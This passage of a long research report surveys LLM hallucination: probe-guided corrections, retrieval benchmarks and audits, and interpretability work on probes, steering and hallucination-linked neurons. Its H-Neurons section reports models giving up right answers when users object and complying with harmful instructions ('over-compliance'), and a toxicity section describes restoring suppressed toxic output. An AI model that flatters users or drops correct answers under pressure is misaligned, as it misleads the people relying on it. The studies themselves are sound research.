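The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The remaining 35 came from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model, with no reinforcement learning, produced about 31% fewer hallucinations when the system flagged its claims and inserted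 its corrections in the same way.

Without the probes, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the 10-point improvement did not come from saying less. The larger reduction depends on keeping the probes running, and they caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations.

Gemma's internal states contained information that it did not express well in words. When Prasad and colleagues asked it to grade its own candidate corrections from 1 to 10 and used the best-rated ones, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when the probes chose from the same candidates. Of the hallucinations the probes caught, the trained model retracted 36% and replaced 22% with a correct claim. It made these corrections without a search tool, so at least some of its errors probably concerned facts it had stored but failed to recall the first time.

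## Experiments and audits of retrieval

Training a model to abstain prevents errors but leaves the user without an answer. Retrieval can supply one by letting the model consult documents. Lewis and colleagues named this approach retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and Shuster and colleagues reported in 2021 that it reduced hallucination in conversation.

Retrieval now works very well on short questions. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 reaches 95.1% with web search. Around 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left to improve. Retrieval works less well for longer answers to more specialised questions, and in commercial products.

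### One question through a retrieval system

Suppose a user asks whether SimpleQA contains questions whose answers change over time. The correct answer is no, because its designers required answers that stay the same. A typical system goes through six steps to produce a cited answer, and each step can add an error.

1. *Query.* The model turns the question into search terms. If the user wrote only "does it have changing answers?" in the middle of a conversation, the model has to work out what "it" is, and a mistake sends the search after a different benchmark.
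2. *Search.* The system compares the terms with an index of pages, either by matching words or by comparing vectors that represent meaning. It may miss the original paper, or find it as a PDF file that the model can't open.
3. *Ranking.* The system sorts the results by estimated relevance and keeps a few. A popular blog post with a loose summary may rank above the paper.
4. *Insertion.* The system trims the chosen pages to a fixed length and adds them to the prompt. Trimming can remove the one sentence that answers the question.
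5. *Answer.* The model writes a reply from these passages and from its parametric knowledge. It may misread a passage, combine two facts wrongly, or fill a gap from memory.
6. *Citation.* The model attaches sources to its claims. A source may not exist, or it may exist and say something else.

Fan and colleagues give an example of the last mistake from this report's own subject. A model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real and the model gave its details correctly, so a reader would have to open it to find that the benchmark requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

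Small failure rates add up over six steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only 74% of the time. The 95% is made up, and real systems can do better than this calculation implies, because a model may still answer correctly from its training when the search fails.

### HalluHard and the effect of switching search on

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen them in training. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions per conversation. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

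Outside programming, the benchmark grades individual claims. One model extracts the cited claims from each answer, and the benchmark samples up to five of them. A judge model then searches for the cited source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. SAFE, an earlier automatic checker, read only the short extracts in search results, which often leave out evidence in a table or footnote. For programming, the judge grades whole answers and flags any that install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

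Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took them about ten hours. The two agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE matched it 81.8% of the time. Since roughly one in eight of the judge's verdicts differs from theirs, a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

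The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that ran both with and without web search.

| Model | Search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | on | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

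Search halved Opus's average and cut GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. Most of the benefit was in research and medicine. Search didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in programming, where the small increases could easily be chance. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the levels are out of date, but comparing each model with and without search still isolates the effect of search.

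In law, reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate more than search did. Without search, the rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 33.5% at the default reasoning setting. Adding search left it at 35.6%, so a lack of documents was probably not the model's main difficulty. More reasoning didn't always help, though. The rate was lower at the low setting (28.8%) than at the default, and lowest at the high setting (25.7%). DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

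The high rates without search don't mean that most of what these models write is false, because HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. A model without search therefore has to remember which paper contains which detail, and few human experts could do that for a paper with ten citations. On LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about widely documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinate on only about 1% of claims without search.

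### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed on the research questions. Subtracting the claims with a bad reference from all the hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a sound reference for something it doesn't support. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Model | Search | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported, of claims with a sound reference |
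|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | on | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers, but almost the same share of GPT-5.2's claims were unsupported as before. Because search gave GPT-5.2 more claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share of those claims fell, but only to about half. A link that opens and leads to the right paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

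Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved, so they would have had to write about details they had never read. Opus also cited more encyclopaedic pages than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Some of Opus's advantage may come from citing pages that are easier to open and summarise, so I hesitate to conclude from these figures alone that it is better at reading sources.

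In a conversation, the model's own earlier answers become another unreliable document in the prompt. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones, and the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the domains that require citations. It fell in programming, apparently because the simulated user started with a broad request and then narrowed it to a single function or bug.

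### When the documents do not contain the answer

A retrieval error can come from poor documents or from poor use of good ones. To separate these causes, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

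A live system can use this definition because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. A context can also be sufficient under this definition but false. A page that gives someone's birthday wrong is sufficient for a question about that birthday, so a system that checks only for sufficiency will repeat the mistake.

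Joren and colleagues sorted questions from three benchmarks in this way. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient documents, even though the documents are a fixed part of the benchmark. They then tested four 2024 models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B. The models were right more often with sufficient documents, but when they weren't right, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some of these errors were failures to combine facts that were all in the documents, which better search alone would not have prevented.

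With insufficient documents, the models gave more wrong answers, but the stronger ones still got 35–62% of the questions right. Often they could answer from memory alone. They could also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, or combine a document with memorized information. For example, one question was which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents named the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to supply the role from memory. Even after removing the questions that a model could answer with no documents, Joren and colleagues found many right answers given with insufficient documents.

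A system that abstained whenever the documents were insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. They used logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the two inputs to predict whether the answer is a hallucination, and the system abstains if the predicted risk is above a chosen limit. On HotpotQA, another benchmark that requires combining facts, Gemini answered about 70% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was more than 5 points higher than with confidence alone. The label did not help Gemma on Musique, where the best weight for the label was zero.

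They also tried fine-tuning models on examples where the answer was "I don't know". This often raised the share of right answers, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral 3 abstained more but gave fewer right answers. TruthRL, which used reinforcement learning, later did much better, cutting Llama's errors by more than half when the model was given retrieved documents.

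### Why extra text can make a model answer when it should abstain

Adding documents made all three of the larger models in Joren and colleagues' tests abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Retrieval is meant to help a model answer questions on which it would otherwise abstain, provided the new answers are right. But without documents, Gemini had abstained on every question, so every wrong answer it gave with them was an error that retrieval added.

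The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a model trained to abstain. After TruthRL, Llama attempted 55% of the CRAG questions without documents and 76% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 70% to 74%, but its error rate also rose, from 16.3% to 19.4%, because the increase in attempts (*a*) outweighed the increase in accuracy (*p*) in the earlier formula, *a*(1 − *p*). The documents were still helpful for most purposes, since they added about 18 percentage points of right answers and 3 points of errors.

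Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident. This might happen because the context supplies an answer of the right form. A model that has never learned a person's birthday normally spreads its probability over many dates. If the prompt contains a page that mentions one date, such as that of a book launch, the model may give that date every time. Checking whether repeated answers agree, which worked well on SimpleQA without search, would then fail to detect the error, because the answers would agree on the wrong date.

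An experiment on short questions without search suggests that partial information has a similar effect. Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers that were either invented or real but obscure. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. They suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, whereas an invented title leaves none. An irrelevant or incomplete document in the prompt may encourage guessing in the same way.

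### When a document contradicts what the model remembers

In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted the answers the models had given from memory. According to Joren and colleagues, the passages either had a wrong name substituted for the right one or came from a language model asked to support the wrong answer. The models often accepted a false passage if it was coherent. When they received passages supporting both answers, they tended to favour the one that matched their memory.

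When a retrieved page conflicts with a model's memory, the model has to judge how reliable the page is and whether the fact is likely to have changed since its training. A model whose training data ended in 2023 may remember Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, but it should accept a reliable page about the 2024 Games. It should not accept a page that says the Games were held on Mars, unless the user asked only what the page says. Always trusting the page or always trusting memory would get one of these cases wrong.

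Joren and colleagues found that, even when the documents contained enough information to answer the question, some errors arose because the document disagreed with the benchmark's official answer. A model that reported the document faithfully was then marked wrong.

### Audits of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software promised that retrieval would solve the problem of hallucination. Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. Their questions included bar-exam problems and questions about legal rules and changes in the law. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited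 a source that did not support the answer's claims.

Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general chatbot model without these companies' legal databases, hallucinated more often. This result supports using retrieval in law, but it doesn't support the companies' advertising. Unlike HalluHard, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may also differ from GPT-4 in their models, instructions and much else.

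Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from this audit. Nearly two years later, Opus 4.5 with search had a hallucination rate of 33.0% on them. That rate can't be compared with the audit's to judge progress, because the audit graded whole answers to single questions, while HalluHard graded individual claims over three turns and required a citation for each.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

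One of the largest audits of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, working with the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to the BBC/EBU report. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of all answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, noted in its coverage that 81% of all answers had some problem when minor ones were included.

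This study counts more than hallucinations as "issues". An assistant might present a broadcaster's satire as fact, or credit an agency's story to the website that republished it. In the second case, everything the assistant says about the event can still be correct. Misattribution still matters to publishers, since readers may blame a broadcaster for a claim it never made.

An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable figure had fallen to 37% in the later study. Because the rate changed this much within months, the 2025 figures may be a poor guide to present products. The EBU (2025) called for continuous independent monitoring and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

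Audits like these measure what users receive, which laboratory tests often don't, but they are poor at identifying the cause of an error. If an assistant credits a claim to the wrong broadcaster, the search may have returned a copy of the story, the ranking may have put the copy first, or the model may have confused two pages in its prompt. Outside auditors can't rerun the product with one step changed to find out which.

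### Is looking something up a kind of knowledge?

One can argue that a lower error rate with search does not mean the model knows more. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard's research questions was 29.6% with search and 84.0% without it, although the model had the same weights in both runs. On this view, retrieval improves the system that contains the model but does not change the model itself.

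I think this is correct about stored facts, but it leaves out much of what the model does. In these systems the model often chooses the search terms, identifies passages that are about the wrong Paris, and combines facts from different pages, and training can make it better at these tasks. TruthRL, for example, raised Llama's share of right answers on CRAG only when the model had documents, so a test without search would not have shown the improvement.

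People also depend on references, and we don't think less of a doctor for checking a dose. But we expect the doctor to know which table to check and to notice if it is for adults when the patient is a child, which takes knowledge that isn't in the table. Models also seem to need knowledge beyond the reference, since they answered some of Joren and colleagues' questions only by combining an incomplete document with what they had learned in training.

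To measure this ability, one has to give the same documents to different models, or to one model before and after training. Comparing a model's answers with and without search can't measure it, because the documents change while the model stays the same. It also helps to include documents that lack the information needed to answer. For example, one could remove every passage about unchanging answers from the SimpleQA paper, give the rest to a model, and ask again whether the benchmark's answers change over time. A competent reader would reply that the text no longer settles the question.

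## What measurements inside the model show

In the 1,000-question example, counting answers could not show whether the model had learned new facts or had become better at recalling stored ones. Researchers can look for the difference in a model's internal states, but they have to find out by experiment what those states represent. This is because, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, a model acquires its own strategies during training, and its developers don't understand most of them.

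### Probes, causal tracing and steering

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has an internal state for every token, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. There are three common ways to study these states:

- A *probe* predicts a property from a state. For example, after training on many true and false statements, it can classify "The city of Seattle is in France" as false from the state at the end of the prompt.
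- *Causal tracing* copies a state from one run into another. For example, a researcher records the state at "Paris" in "The city of Paris is in France", puts it in place of the state at "Seattle" in the false sentence, and checks whether the model now judges that sentence to be true.
- *Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to a state. For example, adding a direction for unfamiliar names can make a model refuse a question about a famous basketball player.

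A successful probe shows only that a state contains some information. Causal tracing and steering also show that changing the state changes the output.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used all three methods to compare base models with their post-trained versions. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning alone, and in its developer's fully post-trained Instruct version.

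For causal tracing, they used pairs of true and false statements, like those about Paris and Seattle. They copied one state at a time from the true statement's run into the false one's, and measured how far this moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Averaging over all the pairs in a dataset gave a map of which layers and tokens mattered. The tokens that mattered were the subject, the object and the last token. Across seven datasets, the correlation between Llama's base map and its post-trained maps ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 means the same pattern. A dataset of facts taken from the fine-tuning data gave the same result.

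These correlations somewhat overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so two maps agree wherever neither shows a strong effect. Even so, individual values differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each map is also an average over many statements, so it shows where a model processes facts of a certain type, but not which facts it has stored.

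Copying internal states between models is a more direct test. Du and colleagues found that copying states from a base model into its post-trained version almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. The post-trained model could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed some that the base model could not use. If post-training had only added a filter to the output, copying should have worked equally well in both directions.

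Du and colleagues also looked for a *truthfulness direction*, which is the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones. They built it from five datasets and tested it as a probe on a sixth. The table shows how many statements it classified correctly in Llama.

| Statements tested | Base model's direction, base model | Base model's direction, Instruct model | Instruct model's direction, Instruct model |
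|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Classes of animal | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| Assorted facts | 77.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

The base model's direction works about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own. Adding or subtracting it also steered the Instruct model's answers, moving them by 66–90% of the greatest possible amount, compared with 62–88% for the Instruct model's own direction.

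In the first row, the same direction classified 81% of the statements about cities correctly in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model, so the internal states themselves must have changed. Post-training apparently separated true statements from false ones more clearly along a direction that already existed. This is a small piece of evidence that post-training affects more than what a model says, but a change this large appeared in only one dataset, and the Instruct model may simply have been better at following the prompt's true-or-false format.

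Post-training did, however, largely change how the model represented refusal of harmful requests. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse all the harmless requests in a sample, but adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance, though, and the two may work differently inside the model.

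Du and colleagues could not explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. They examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that raise or lower confidence without changing which answer ranks first, much like the temperature setting. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons probably don't cause the poorer calibration after RLHF.

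### Right answers that a model never writes

If post-training leaves most of the stored facts where they were, the next question is whether the model had more facts than it could express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this question a precise form. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question with a set of candidate answers, the score is

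*K* = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

A model has perfect knowledge of the answer when *K* is 1. *K* depends on how the answers are scored. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their *internal* score came from a probe that read the model's internal state after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. The model has hidden knowledge if *K* is reliably higher with the internal score than with the best external one.

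This test is stricter than most probing experiments because it compares candidate answers to the same question. A probe that classifies separate statements could succeed by detecting that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having any idea of the right one.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in only three pairs, because Gemma gave "BMW" a high probability. Asking Gemma to check each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

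The full test had about 1,700 questions on who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues took 1,000 random samples per question, plus the most probable answer, from the post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, internal knowledge was 40% higher than external knowledge in relative terms, so a model with an external *K* of 0.50 would have an internal *K* of 0.70.

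The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small mainly because it was good at checking answers. Its gap was considerably larger when measured against the probability of writing an answer. So showing a model the answer and asking whether it is correct can recover some of what the model fails to produce unprompted, without access to its internal states.

For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

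Luck may account for part of this. If a question has only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking will put the correct answer first one time in five. A useful control would count how often a random ranking does as well as the probe on the same questions. However, the probe's training should have worked against such answers, because its positive examples were answers the model had given as its most probable response. A probe that had merely learned to favour probable answers would have ranked these low.

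The hidden answers are hard to use. Across the three models, the most probable answer was correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, this method would have reached 32.0%, so most of the possible improvement could not be achieved because the models never produced the correct answers.

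Reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model samples, so it will almost never reward an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts. It has no direct way to strengthen that answer, though it can still help indirectly by making the model better at recalling facts in general.

### Whether storage or recall limits larger models

Gekhman and colleagues' models had at most nine billion parameters. Outsiders usually can't examine the internal states of much larger models, so the best evidence about them comes from their behaviour. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, and also studied which facts the models failed to recall.

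In this test, Gemini 3 Pro did worse on rare facts than on popular ones mostly because it failed to recall facts it had encoded. It encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without intermediate reasoning, a difference of about 21 points. This result runs against the assumption, often made by researchers, that models get obscure facts wrong because they never stored them.

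GPT-5 also recalled fewer encoded facts when the question reversed the order of the source text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). Reversing the order did not make multiple-choice questions harder for the models. They could recognise the answer but could not always produce it, much as Llama in *Inside-Out* could approve an answer that it seldom wrote.

Larger models improve mostly by storing more facts. The share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. The share that was encoded but that the model could not recall rose with model size, to as much as 40% without reasoning, because larger models had more stored facts that they could fail to recall.

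Reasoning before answering let GPT-5 and other reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needs a chain of deductions, so the reasoning probably helped the models find facts they had already encoded. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

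Calderon and colleagues suggest that whether knowledge is hidden may depend largely on context, and that if the prompt were closer to the text the model learned a fact from, the model would state the fact even when it seems readable only from internal states. This is a fair point about *Inside-Out*, which used the same wording for all 1,000 samples for a question. An answer that never appears under one wording could be common under another. Under both accounts, the model has stored the fact, and training could make it easier to recall.

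### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Some of the difference between right and wrong answers may come from a small number of identifiable parts. In a model's feed-forward layers, each unit, or neuron, adds its own list of numbers to the state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that were unusually active during hallucinations. They selected them in three steps:

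1. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever abstaining.
2. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. For each neuron, Gao and colleagues calculated its *contribution*, which is the size of the numbers it adds divided by the size of the layer's total output. They averaged this over the answer words, and separately over the other words.
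3. They trained a classifier to respond only to the answer words of wrong responses. A penalty on the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

The classifier used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model. Gao and colleagues tested it on single responses to new questions, with half of the responses right and half wrong, and compared it with a classifier built from the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns are for questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap".

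| Model | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, random neurons | Biomedical | Biomedical, random neurons | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 59.4% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 69.5% | 52.8% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 72.0% | 61.8% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
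| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 66.0% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 74.3% | 66.9% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Gao and colleagues describe the improvement over random neurons as consistent, but Llama 3.1 8B is one clear exception. For that model, the classifier was right on only 43.1% of the responses about invented things, which is worse than both the random neurons and a coin toss. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using random neurons was right on 80.9% of these responses, so most of the signal did not depend on which neurons the method selected.

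Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow a misleading passage, give up a right answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful instructions. In some models, however, compliance fell at intermediate factors. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model hallucinates partly because the user expects an answer.

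If that is right, reducing the neurons' activity would lower errors by making a model less likely to answer, without giving it any new facts. Gao and colleagues say that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination without making the model less useful.

H-Neurons seem to exist before post-training. In all six models, classifiers trained on the post-trained version also detected hallucinations better than chance in the base version. In most of the models, post-training changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. This fits the theoretical result that pretraining alone is enough to produce hallucinations.

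### Whether the neurons are special

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and detection worked again. Given one hallucinated and one correct response chosen at random, Gemma's classifier scored the hallucinated one higher 81% of the time on TriviaQA and 97% on biomedical questions, but only 63% on a set of real search queries.

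However, they found little reason to think that the selected neurons were the only ones that could do this. When several neurons are active together, the penalty on the weights tends to keep one of them, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. Resampling the training data changed many of the choices. With a penalty that instead spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked near the top.

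Switching off the neurons that predict errors also had only a small effect. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. The model may have lost points by becoming more cautious, because Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as incorrect.

The signal also depends on the type of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five models with three to eight billion parameters. Within a subject, the classifiers correctly ranked a wrong answer above a right one an average of 78% of the time. On a different subject this fell to 56%, where chance is 50%. The subjects included moral judgments, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in program code, where a wrong answer is not quite the same as an invented fact. Neurons identified on one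 set of short factual questions therefore seem to predict errors on another, as Gao and colleagues found, but not mistakes in general.

### How a model detects an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal for whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a state *x* down into a sum of directions:

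*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*s are directions from a very long list, and nearly all of the *a*s are zero for any given state. The directions with nonzero *a*s often correspond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a type of word.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for directions that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. The directions that did this best were in the middle layers. One direction for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

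Steering the model along these directions changed its behaviour. Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question it received, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the known-name direction was added. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

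The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. When the model answers a question about a song, parts of its attention layers carry the relevant details from the song's title to the end of the prompt. When the direction is active, these parts attend less to the title, so the model retrieves less about the song.

This study is more directly relevant to training against hallucination than the others. To reduce hallucination, Google had trained the chat version of Gemma 2 partly on examples of refusal. Yet Ferrando and colleagues found the two directions in the base model, which had not had that training. The training therefore probably connected an existing signal to a new response. This would help explain how TruthRL could cut Llama's errors while losing almost no right answers, and why rewards based on internal states can work.

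Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and a question about something familiar activates features that switch this circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, the circuit may still switch off, and the model then makes up an answer. This would explain why models hallucinate more about obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones.

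It also shows that the signal is limited, since a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person, such as a birthday. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this form of self-knowledge may apply only to recalling facts.

### Toxic language after preference training

The most cited evidence that post-training hides behaviour without removing it concerns toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, an old, small model with 355 million parameters. They found neurons whose output made insults and swear words more likely. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimization, and its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

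The toxic neurons' outputs had barely changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Small changes across many layers had shifted the model's states away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues call this bypassing the capability, and they restored the toxic behaviour by making those neurons easy to activate again.

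Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They set the toxic neurons to their post-training activity levels and left everything else as it was. This produced only 2.5–24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from slight changes in activity across all the feed-forward neurons. The changes in just over half of these neurons reduced toxicity and the others increased it, for a large net reduction. The toxic neurons therefore remain after training, but reducing their activity is a minor part of how the training works.

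Toxicity is an imperfect analogy for hallucination. A model has learned swear words and can be kept from using them. But when it invents a stranger's birthday, its weights often contain no false date to suppress, only a tendency to produce some date. The analogy works better for common misconceptions, which a base model learns from its training text and may well retain after it stops asserting them.

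The high similarity between the weights before and after training is also only weak evidence that nothing important changed. Tiny adjustments across the whole network more than halved the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium. Adjustments of the same size might improve a model's recall, so one can't conclude from the weights alone that training merely hid something.

### Telling suppressed errors from better recall

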